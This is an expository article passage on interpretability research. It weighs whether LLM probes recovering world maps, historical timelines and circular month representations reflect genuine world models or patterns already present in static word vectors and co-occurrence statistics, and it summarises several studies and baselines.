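Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

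They concluded that LLMs "possess basic ingredients of a world model". The wording is fairly modest, and they say that a causal model of the world would need coordinates but that coordinates are not themselves such a model.

Gurnee and Tegmark also recognized that their map could be misleading. Suppose an LLM's activations contain a yes-or-no feature for each country and no finer information about location. A probe can multiply the France feature by about 46, the Kenya feature by 0 and the Brazil feature by −10, add up the results for all countries, and get a decent latitude for any place on Earth. On a plot, the places would cluster at the centres of their countries, and the plot would still look like a world map. But the geometry would come from the labels used to fit the probe, because the activations would only encode which country each place is in.

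To test this, they left out one country at a time, fitted the probe on the rest and applied it to the missing country. They measured proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Plots showed the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, while leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance. They called the country result weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional features could also produce it.

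### Earlier maps from text

Ruder was not the only one who quickly replied that this was old news. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the results but rejected the argument, writing that a correlation between where cities are and what people say about them is "no substitute for a map". Marcus also published an email from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had noticed that the decoded map put a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis proposed asking the LLM for the distance between one of those cities and a correctly placed one. If the answer doesn't reflect the wrong position, the LLM isn't using the map.

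That test is hard to interpret because the error may come from the probe rather than the model. A model could encode a city's position correctly in a form that a single linear fit over thousands of places gets wrong. Davis also objected that the probe treats longitude as a straight line from −180° to 180°, without joining the ends.

The precedents go back well before word2vec. *Language encodes geographical information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) applied latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of which words occur in which documents, to newspaper text and computed a similarity for every pair of the 50 largest US cities. Multidimensional scaling then placed similar cities close together, and their positions correlated with the true longitudes and latitudes. Simple co-occurrence counts gave the same result. The maps came from the similarities alone, whereas fitting a probe requires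 thousands of known coordinates.

In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh recovered spatial structure for Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*, and by 2015 Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues were probing word embeddings for attributes of real places. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti and colleagues (2022) concluded from maps built with word embeddings that the human mind does not strictly need any spatial computation to form a geographical map.

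Gurnee and Tegmark knew much of this literature but objected that it covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. This objection applies less to *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), in which Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard used 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each city's name into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and compared word2vec with GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. Each model's score was the fraction by which its probe's error was lower than that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates.

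With a linear probe, word2vec removed 50% of the error, BERT-large removed 56%, and the other four models removed between 36% and 47%. With a small nonlinear network as the probe, word2vec removed the most error, 67%. All of these maps were poor in absolute terms, with average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 km, which is enough to get the continent right but little else. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the contextual models had no significant advantage over word2vec.

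Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the lower scores in that comparison to model size, since its largest model had 345 million parameters and the largest Llama-2 has 70 billion. Llama-2's much higher scores support this explanation, but they came from a different set of places and a different measure, and nobody had yet tested static vectors on the new dataset.

### The same names with static vectors

Barenholtz ran that comparison and released two versions with very different numbers. The first, from March 2026, used 272 cities, partly chosen by hand for vocabulary coverage. The October 2026 revision drops that analysis and uses the original 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. On this full dataset, averaged static vectors reach R² values between 0.42 and 0.59. MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, the announcement by the author's own group, still gives the first version's values of 0.71 to 0.87.

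The revision also keeps the original train-test split. Barenholtz reran Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on that split and reproduced the published Llama-2 results.

The table uses two sets of test items. The larger set contains the 6,690 places and 7,316 figures whose names have at least one word in GloVe's vocabulary. The smaller set contains only those that also have a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector, just under 6,000 places and about 4,700 figures. The smaller set is easier for every system. Place scores are R² for latitude, then longitude.

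| System | Places, GloVe-covered | Figures, GloVe-covered | Places with entity vector | Figures with entity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Entity vectors | – | – | about equal to Pythia-2.8B | about equal to Llama-2-7B |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 |

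On the smaller set, fastText is a better static baseline than GloVe, reaching 0.59 and 0.62 for places and 0.61 for figures. Llama-2-7B's layer-0 baseline for year of death (0.52) is close to GloVe's score.

An average of the word vectors in a place name can contain information about latitude because the words give clues to the location. Gurnee and Tegmark report that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country, so "railway station" in a name suggests that the place is in Britain. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, and they rewrote these names in forms like "Iowa's Dallas County", so the average for that name includes the vector for *Iowa*.

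Barenholtz also tested which words the GloVe probe relies on by removing the directions spanned by one category of words from every place vector. Removing country names had the largest effect, lowering R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as removing matched random words. Removing climate words lowered it by 0.019, compared with 0.008 for random words, and removing compass words such as *north* made no significant difference. Most of the signal remained after each removal, so it doesn't depend on one small set of words.

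Static vectors for the few words in each place name reach a bit more than half of Llama-2-7B's R² on places. Entity vectors get much closer to Llama's score. The remaining gap could come from a finer map or from better guesses about which country a place is in, and R² alone can't distinguish the two.

### How far a country label goes

A probe can get a high R² over the whole world even if it places towns badly within each country. Suppose a southern country has towns at latitudes 10, 12 and 14, and a northern one has towns at 50, 52 and 54. Guessing the overall average, 32, for every town gives a total squared error of 2,416. Guessing 12 for every southern town and 52 for every northern one reduces the total to 16, so R² is 0.99. A probe that reversed the order of the towns within each country, predicting 14, 12 and 10 in the south and 54, 52 and 50 in the north, would still score 0.97.

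The real data behave similarly. Barenholtz tested an oracle that is given each place's true country and always guesses that country's average coordinates. Its R² is 0.96 to 0.97, compared with 0.91 for Llama-2-70B, the best model in the original study. An LLM could therefore rise from GloVe's score to well above Llama-2's just by sorting places into countries more accurately, without learning anything about where they lie within those countries.

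Dates are an even more extreme case. Knowing only the century of a figure's death gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, because a hundred years is very little in a dataset that spans three thousand. Knowing only whether the person died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later gives 0.80, slightly above Llama-2-7B's 0.78. So although a plot with an R² of 0.78 looks like a timeline, knowing these three periods is enough to get that score.

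To measure ordering within groups, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates and correlated what was left. The correlations are weak for every model tested. For Llama-2-7B they are 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and for Pythia-2.8B they are 0.20 and 0.12. Within centuries, the correlation is 0.12 for Llama-2-7B and 0.05 for GloVe and word2vec.

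Barenholtz concludes that the LLMs' advantage lies mostly in picking the right country and the right century, and expects that richer word associations would improve this kind of sorting too. This is plausible, since off-the-shelf static vectors already differ a good deal. Averaged over the two coordinates, GloVe scores 0.50, word2vec 0.56 and fastText 0.59, each on the names it covers. But the expectation is still an extrapolation, and the direct test would be to train static vectors on something like Llama-2's two trillion tokens and see where the score stops rising.

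### Leaving out whole continents

If an LLM encoded latitude along one direction that meant the same thing everywhere, a probe trained on four continents should predict latitude on the fifth. Barenholtz tried this, holding out each continent in turn and pooling the predictions.

Every system failed. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe had −0.52 and −0.89, so both did worse than guessing the average of all the places every time. With Europe missing from the training data, Llama-2-7B's median latitude error for European places was 34°, about the difference in latitude between Paris and Dakar, compared with 3° under an ordinary random split. Llama-2-7B wasn't always the most accurate system, either. Its median latitude error in the Americas was 27°, compared with 16° for word2vec.

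Davis's complaint explains why the longitude figures overstate the failure. The scoring treats places just either side of the 180° line as almost 360° apart. This is how Pythia's median error for Oceania could be 181°, when two points on a globe are never more than 180° of longitude apart. But the latitude predictions also failed, and latitude has no such problem.

This result counts against a single worldwide coordinate direction, at least one that ridge regression can find from four continents. It fits better with features for countries or regions, whose positions the probe has to learn from labelled examples. It isn't decisive, because a regression with 4,096 inputs can fit four continents in many ways, some of which use features that are misleading on the fifth.

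The original country test was easier. When Slovenia is left out, Croatia and Austria stay in the training data, and Slovenian places probably share many associations with both. A probe can interpolate from these neighbours without any global map. A probe on static vectors should be able to do some of this too, so partial success on missing countries is not strong evidence for anything beyond similarity between neighbours.

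The LLMs did better with dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left out one at a time. Llama-2-7B had a pooled R² of 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B 0.11, so both narrowly passed a test that the averaged static vectors from GloVe and word2vec failed, with R² below zero. In the three middle periods, which have labelled figures on both sides, Llama-2-7B's median error was between 97 and 133 years, and GloVe's was between 156 and 183. Llama-2-7B's median error rose to 509 years for people who died before 1150, so the timeline doesn't extend far past the data used to fit it.

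### The local geography that a world probe misses

The low within-country correlations are weak support for the deflationary reading. A probe fitted to the whole world reduces its error a great deal by separating Norway from Kenya and almost not at all by placing Lyon north of Marseille. It may therefore order French towns badly because of how it was fitted, even if the model encodes their locations.

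Barenholtz's own data show that this happened. One analysis removed from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from country membership, then trained a new probe on the remainder. R² dropped to about 0.01. A large drop was unavoidable because differences within countries make up only 3% to 4% of the total variance. But the within-country correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. In Pythia-2.8B it reached 0.47 and 0.49. The activations contained a fair amount of local geography that the world probe had not captured.

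Static vectors also contain some of this geographic information. The next step was to repeat the residualizing described earlier, along with its random control, after removing country membership. The table gives the correlations for Llama-2-7B.

| Removed from Llama-2-7B's activations | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
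| Country or century | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Country or century, and the static part | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Country or century, and a random part | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Removing the static part nearly eliminates the little ordering of dates within centuries, so there is no sign of a fine timeline beyond word associations. Most of the ordering of places within countries survives, but some is lost, since the 95% intervals for the difference from random removal exclude zero for both latitude and longitude. This loss is larger than the correlations suggest. The squared correlation, which is the share of within-country variance that the probe accounts for, falls by about a quarter for latitude and over two fifths for longitude.

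The remaining signal could still consist of word associations that GloVe lacks, and the removal catches only linear relations. The problem with countries can also occur with provinces. If activations contain features for provinces, a probe can assign each province a position and score well within countries, even without a finer map.

Every place in Gurnee and Tegmark's American data is in the same country, so country membership cannot help a probe tell them apart. A probe trained only on these places reached 0.80 with Llama-2-7B and 0.86 with Llama-2-70B, far better than the world probe's local ordering would suggest. State features may explain much of this performance, but when a whole state was missing from the training data, the 70B model's proximity error rose only from 0.121 to 0.188.

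Similarly, the songs, films and books all date from a 70-year span, and probes still predicted their release dates with an R² of 0.79 to 0.89. The headlines cover about a decade, and vocabulary is an obvious possible explanation for those results. One sample headline reads "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", and the words "Socially Distanced" are enough to date it to 2020. Barenholtz reran only the world places and the historical figures, so we don't yet know how well static vectors would do on the American places and the artworks. We would learn more about fine structure from those scores than from a more precise score on the world places.

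The comparison also makes the static entity vectors look closer to Llama-2-7B than they are at locating a typical place. The Llama-2-7B probe has a median error of about 760 km, against 2,450 km for the entity vectors. Much of this gap doesn't show up in R², which squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh thousands of small improvements.

The other advantage is that an entity vector already belongs to one specific entity, while Llama-2 has to identify the entity from its name, which can be ambiguous. For example, the United States has 31 Washington Counties, though Gurnee and Tegmark removed most duplicate county and city names from the American dataset to limit such cases. So although the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates, this doesn't show that Pythia identifies places without contextual computation.

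The decoding results support a hierarchy of regions that is accurate for continents and countries but less consistent below that level. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly conjectured that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and encodes each place as a combination of the nearest ones. If the mesh is fine enough, it is a map for most purposes. It is still unclear whether the model also encodes how the regions lie relative to one another or whether the probe learns this from its labels, though the continent test weakly favors the second explanation. Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on single neurons also changed the decade the model predicted for a work. This is causal evidence, which none of these comparisons addresses.

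### Larger and newer models

The largest LLM that Barenholtz reran was Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and the revised paper lists this as a limitation. Size could matter most for fine detail. Increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters added only 0.03 to the R² for world places, but 0.14 for New York and 0.18 for headlines.

*There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a replication on the slightly newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, addressed Davis's complaint about longitude. It trained probes to predict positions in three dimensions, where no artificial edge runs through the Pacific. The average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. The test left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had failed to name their country, so the obvious baseline would be guessing the middle of each country. One commenter suspected that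 very simple word-association models would give similar results.

Other studies question the model directly instead of probing its activations. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) reports distance errors of about 215 km for Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters and 326 km for Qwen 72B when they had to give a location from memory. The places differ from those in the probing studies, so the errors aren't directly comparable. Still, a linear probe on one layer doesn't necessarily recover everything a model can work out. The paper cautions against relying on LLMs as geographic databases.

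*GPSBench* (2026) tests the reverse task, giving models coordinates and asking for place names. Gemini-2.5-Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. Accuracy should fall as the number of possible answers grows, so the drop from country to city doesn't prove that the models lack a finer map. The province scores are more informative, since they require knowing where in a country a point lies. Accuracy also changed relatively little when the benchmark added random noise to the coordinates, which is evidence against the models relying on memorized pairs of coordinates and names.

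Tests like this have an advantage over probing place names because the input contains no name whose associations could supply the answer. The blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* draws maps this way by asking a model whether each point on a grid of coordinates is land or water.

There is little evidence of an existing map at the scale of a single city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 9 to 20 billion parameters to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Without further training, two of the models scored below a baseline that picks a listing description at random, and the third scored only slightly above it. The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses real Airbnb descriptions and the score measures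 similarity of wording. Even so, the models scored far below versions fine-tuned on the listings.

When Chu and colleagues fine-tuned their models, they kept parts of each city out of the training data, much as the continent test holds out parts of the world. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best at reproducing descriptions of locations they had trained on. Models that received a continuous encoding of position, in which nearby points have similar vectors, did better in the held-out areas. Recalling known places is therefore different from having a layout that extends to unknown ones, and a probe's high R² on famous places mostly measures recall.

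Some new decoding studies still lack a static baseline. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector. They subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, then ranked State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and several years of news along it. The speeches came out in roughly chronological order.

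For the news, the control was an axis built from randomly chosen texts, which should give no ordering. Like shuffled labels, this guards against chance patterns in high-dimensional vectors, but it doesn't rule out vocabulary as the source of the ordering. Averaged GloVe vectors might well put a 1990 speech about the Soviet Union and a 2015 speech about ISIS in the right order.

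## Why do word counts alone produce circles, timelines and maps?

Static word vectors contain some geography and chronology, although nobody built either in. Karkada and colleagues derived the reason from co-occurrence counts, and their derivation also covers shapes that other researchers first noticed in LLMs, the best known of which is a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that two LLMs, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, have circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar loops for colours and for dates in a text embedding model from OpenAI. Word counts are enough to produce a circle that places December next to January, even though this looks like something a model would have to work out.

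### The table behind the vectors

The theory starts from a close relative of PMI. For two words i and j,

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))].

The numerator is the pair's probability minus the probability expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of those two probabilities. For the earlier pair of words that occur together five times as often as chance, M* is 4/3 ≈ 1.33, compared with a PMI of 1.61. The two measures are nearly equal for weaker associations. At 1.2 times chance, both are about 0.18. M* stays between −2 and 2, while PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together.

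An eigenvector of such a table is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its pattern when multiplied by the table and only changes in size. The factor by which it changes is its eigenvalue, and a large eigenvalue means that the pattern accounts for a lot of the table. An earlier paper by Karkada and others showed that word2vec training approximately finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If v₁, v₂ and so on are these eigenvectors and λ₁, λ₂ and so on their eigenvalues, the vector for word i is

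(√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), √λ₃ v₃(i), …).

The counts therefore determine the result of training. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight, and computed vectors for the 25,000 most common words from these counts, without training.

### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose the association between two months depends only on the time between them. In a twelve-by-twelve table of these associations, January and February have the same entry as November and December, and as December and January. Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

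The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves. To see why, number the months from 0 to 11 and give month j the value cos(2πnj/12), which goes through n full cycles in a year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve values, where a month d steps away has weight c(d). The month d steps ahead and the month d steps behind have the same weight, and

cos(θ + φ) + cos(θ − φ) = 2 cos θ cos φ.

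Together they contribute the month's own value, cos θ, times a number that is the same for every month. The whole wave therefore comes out as the same wave multiplied by

λₙ = Σ c(d) cos(2πnd/12), with d running from 0 to 11.

The same holds for sines, so the waves come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. The slowest pair gives each month the coordinates cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12), which place the months in order around a circle, 30° apart.

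How prominent the circle is depends on how quickly the association fades. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits the months well. They treat the year as an interval of length 2 with its ends joined, and use a constant σ for the distance over which the association fades. If there are many points, the variance of the components with frequency kₙ = πn is proportional to

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²).

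If σ = 1, which is half a year, then a₁² = 2/(1 + π²) ≈ 0.184 and a₂² = 2/(1 + 4π²) ≈ 0.049, so the first pair of components has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. The exact formula for twelve points gives a ratio of 3.5, and the first pair has about 61% of the variance among the months. A two-dimensional plot normally shows the two components with the most variance, so it shows a clean loop and leaves out the other components.

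Most of what the circle leaves out is the second pair of components, which goes round twice a year and so puts January and July in the same place. Using one of these components as the third axis of the plot raises two opposite parts of the circle and lowers the parts between them. The result is a saddle, which researchers in this field call a Pringle, after the crisp. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* noted that the rings for days and months looked significantly distorted in three dimensions. The theory predicts at least some of that distortion.

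Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The interval between two months alone predicted their entry in the table with an R² of 0.87. The median step from one month to the next was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second; the theory predicts 30° and 60°. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

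The sizes of the eigenvalues match the theory less closely. The theory says the two eigenvalues in each pair should be equal, but the first two were 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two were 0.88 and 0.76. The first pair was about 2.3 times as large as the second. The formula gives a ratio of 3.7 when σ = 1, but 2.3 is also consistent with the theory because, depending on σ, the ratio can range from 1, for an association that fades at once, to 4, for one that hardly fades at all.

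The simple version of the theory also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative ones as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues say this is why they usually get the absolute size of the components wrong, while they get the frequencies and relative sizes right.

### Years and states

Years form a sequence with two ends, so 2020 is not next to 1700. The association between two years can still depend only on the interval between them, but the table is no longer circulant. With exponential decay, the eigenvectors are still waves (shifted to average zero), but the ends now determine their frequencies, and the waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. If σ = 1 and the years run from −1 to 1, the first component completes about 0.65 of a cycle and the second about 1.05. The first rises along most of the sequence, and the second has a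 single hump in the middle, so plotting them against each other gives an open arch. Later components are faster, smaller waves, which explain the "ripples" that other researchers had seen in LLMs' representations of years and number lines.

The Wikipedia vectors follow the predicted curves closely, with visible kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that their word associations differ from those of neighboring years. This breaks the symmetry in the counts and produces the kinks in the vectors.

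For maps, the association has to depend on distance in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues tried this with the 48 contiguous US states. The states don't form a grid, so the researchers computed the eigenvectors numerically from a table in which each entry depends only on the distance between the centres of two states. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues vary slowly across the country, so neighbouring states get similar values. The same kind of pattern appeared in the Wikipedia vectors, in the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small LLM from Google.

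This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months. Karkada and colleagues chose the two constants in their table by eye and made the comparison only by looking at coloured maps. They also left out Gemma's largest component, because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and North Dakota, from the others.

### How a probe turns waves into coordinates

None of these components is simply the year or the latitude. A linear probe can still recover the coordinate, because a straight line is a sum of waves. For x between −1 and 1,

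x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …].

The probe only has to find the weight for each sine wave. It can reach an R² of 0.61 with the first wave, 0.76 with two, 0.83 with three and 0.94 with ten. The remaining squared error is roughly proportional to one over the number of waves. Karkada and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error that falls as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is the number of dimensions. Halving this limit takes about twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2).

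The proof covers sequences and maps whose edges join up, but the test used the years 1900 to 2020, whose ends don't join. Even so, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years spiked when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years. This is ordinary overfitting, and the penalty term in ridge regression removed the spike.

A probe therefore needs only a few slow waves to reach a decent R², and slow waves separate distant regions much better than neighbouring towns. This fits the results of probes on real places, which sorted countries well but ordered the towns inside them poorly. The theory also gives little reason to expect a probe to work on a continent left out of its training data, because a sum of waves fitted to one stretch of a line can take almost any value outside that stretch.

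### Deleting every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months occur near each other. In the Wikipedia table, they set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together as often as expected by chance. They then computed vectors with 1,000 entries from the changed table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted entries.

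This happens because many other words are seasonal. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, while *beach* occurs more often near *August*. *December* and *January* therefore occur near many of the same words, even if they never occur near each other.

Karkada and colleagues turn this into a small model. Each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and at time t it occurs with probability P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is a bump that peaks at zero. If words occur independently once the season is given, averaging over the year gives

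P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. This makes the table for all seasonal words circulant, months included. Its large eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block always has 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, deleting the block hardly matters.

The circle depends on the vectors being short. In the simple theory, vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the zeros, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 entries for 25,000 words, the vectors can capture only patterns that many words share, such as the seasons.

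A second experiment used a table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the month–month entries, and recovered the months in the right order. When the number words *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words, the months had no clear order. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Karkada and colleagues identified seasonal words by how their similarity to the months varied over the year. But adding randomly chosen words, which were not selected this way, also reduced the error, though more slowly.

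This means static vectors would still form a circle of months if every sentence that mentions two months were filtered from the training text. Finding the circle in an LLM trained on the same filtered text would therefore not show that the model had inferred the order of the months.

The arithmetic of *king* − *man* + *woman* has a similar explanation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assumes that each attribute multiplies the probability of two words occurring together by its own factor. PMI takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so a word's vector is a sum of one part for each attribute. *King* then differs from *man* by the same part as *queen* from *woman*, and the analogy holds exactly. Real text is noisier, but on Wikipedia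 the vectors did better at analogies when built from logarithms than from the raw ratios, as the model predicts. Earlier researchers had noticed that analogies survive even after removing from the text all the word pairs that exemplify them, such as king–queen and man–woman. In the model, they survive because the direction for an attribute depends on every word that has it.

### What happens in language models

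All the proofs concern word vectors. The claim about LLMs is only an observation that their activations look the same. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, and the activations at the last token formed the predicted loop. Years formed the predicted arch, but years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 also had similar activations because Gemma splits numbers into digits. This similarity comes from spelling rather than history, and a table of whole words would not produce it.

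The static vector for May lies off the circle of months because most occurrences of *may* in text are the verb. Karkada and colleagues left May out when choosing the axes for their plots. Storan and colleagues instead counted only the uses of *may* as a month, which raised the average match with the theory from 0.90 to 0.96.

Gemma can make this distinction from context. When the prompt was only the name of a month, the activation for May was out of place in every layer. When "The month of the year is" came before the name, the distortion faded from layer to layer until May was between April and June.

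Averaging static vectors can't correct May's position in the circle. The words "The month of the year is" add the same amount to every month's average, so all twelve points shift together and May stays just as far out of place. The correction therefore requires contextual computation. Testing a network with random weights would show whether it also requires training, though random mixing seems unlikely to move May to the right place.

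Karkada and colleagues listed hierarchical concepts (an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal) as a pattern their theory did not explain. Nava and Wyart (2026) have since extended the theory to these concepts in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They use WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and find that the association between two words falls off roughly exponentially with the number of links between them. From this they prove that the eigenvectors divide the tree of concepts from coarse to fine. In their example, the first component varies only with how general a word is, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

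The pattern also held in many small trees of 15 words, both in word2vec-style vectors and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier model. The step from a parent concept to its child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent's own vector, a finding that others had explained by the model having to change one concept without disturbing another.

However, unembeddings are the vectors an LLM uses to score each possible next token, and they don't change with the input. This result therefore compares one set of static vectors with another and doesn't show what the LLM's intermediate layers do with a hierarchy. The study also used only shuffled labels as a baseline and excluded ambiguous words, for which context should matter most.

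### When general text is the wrong baseline

Comparison with word vectors can also mislead in the other direction, as a case from astronomy shows. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that when LLMs are asked which objects are close together in the sky, they arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to spheres, where the waves come in blocks of three, five and seven components. The first block gives the sphere. In the 123-billion-parameter model Mistral Large 2, the higher blocks also appeared in the predicted order, as they did in four of the six other LLMs. An extra component near the top mostly separated stars from constellations.

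Word counts from the same 17 million words of Wikipedia gave a good circle of months but not a map of the sky. The correlation between how strongly two objects were associated in the text and how close they are in the sky was 0.01. The words for these objects mostly have other uses in Wikipedia. Counts from four stargazing guides, with only 131,000 tokens in total, predicted the directions of 39 objects with an average cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Mistral reached 0.92. In a simulation, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind was enough to close the gap, and an LLM's training data plausibly includes that much.

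Storan and colleagues chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their counts correlated with the sky, so the 0.55 is not an independent test, but it does show that suitable text exists. A researcher who had tried only vectors trained on the Wikipedia sample would have seen the null model fail completely and the LLM produce a near-perfect sphere, and could easily have attributed the whole difference to the LLM's computation.

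### From resemblance to prediction

Showing that word2vec has the same structure tells researchers little about how much of a finding is left to explain. The theory makes the null hypothesis more precise. For a given corpus, it predicts which waves appear, in what order and with what relative sizes, before anyone looks at the LLM. Researchers can then look for where the LLM departs from the prediction, as Gemma does with May.

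The waves follow from the symmetry alone, so they appear in any system where the similarity of two months depends only on the time between them. A model that had learned the calendar from an explicit rule would have the same circle as one that had only absorbed word associations, so finding the circle is almost no evidence for either explanation. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the circle.

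The theory also doesn't cover what lies between the points. A table of word pairs determines the positions of the seven weekdays, and the ring is a line that someone draws through them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether that line is meaningful in Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the ring were a continuous scale, uncertainty between two days should produce an activation partway around the ring between them. The study concludes that the days are arranged as spokes rather than a ring.

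*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) measured the departure over whole networks by comparing how different LLMs arrange the same concepts. The LLMs agreed much more when given real contexts than in comparisons that used word2vec and GloVe vectors or scrambled contexts, and the gap widened through the layers. The scrambled contexts are the more useful control because training on similar amounts of similar text could explain why LLMs agree more with one another than with GloVe, but not why scrambling the context reduces their agreement.

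Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, built a null model from the LLM itself. For each attention head, they measured the average attention from each common token to each other token over a corpus. They then ran the network from the input embeddings with these fixed averages in place of real attention, and compared the results with each token's true average activation. The table gives the cosine similarity, averaged over layers, for this model and two simpler ones.

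| What replaces attention | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Word co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Nothing (each token processed alone) | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of average attention. The bottom row makes this look generous. Most of the similarity is already there when the network processes each token alone, and the counts supply only about a third of the further improvement in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-2. (In a third model, Qwen-3-14B, the version with counts ran into numerical trouble, so its much lower score isn't informative.)

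Average attention ignores word order, so whatever it fails to reproduce must come from processing specific to a context. Adler and colleagues used this to find when such processing begins. In checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they replaced the real attention of the 1,000 most common tokens with an estimate built from the averages. Up to about step 100 of training, this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text, even though their predictions had already improved a lot. Soon afterwards, the models began to predict better with real attention, at the same point in training for all three sizes. By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but all three did about equally well with average attention.

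## Do periodic number representations show that a model has learned modular structure?

Month embeddings form a circle because of how often words occur together. LLMs' number embeddings are also periodic, partly because of an even simpler statistic, how often each number occurs.

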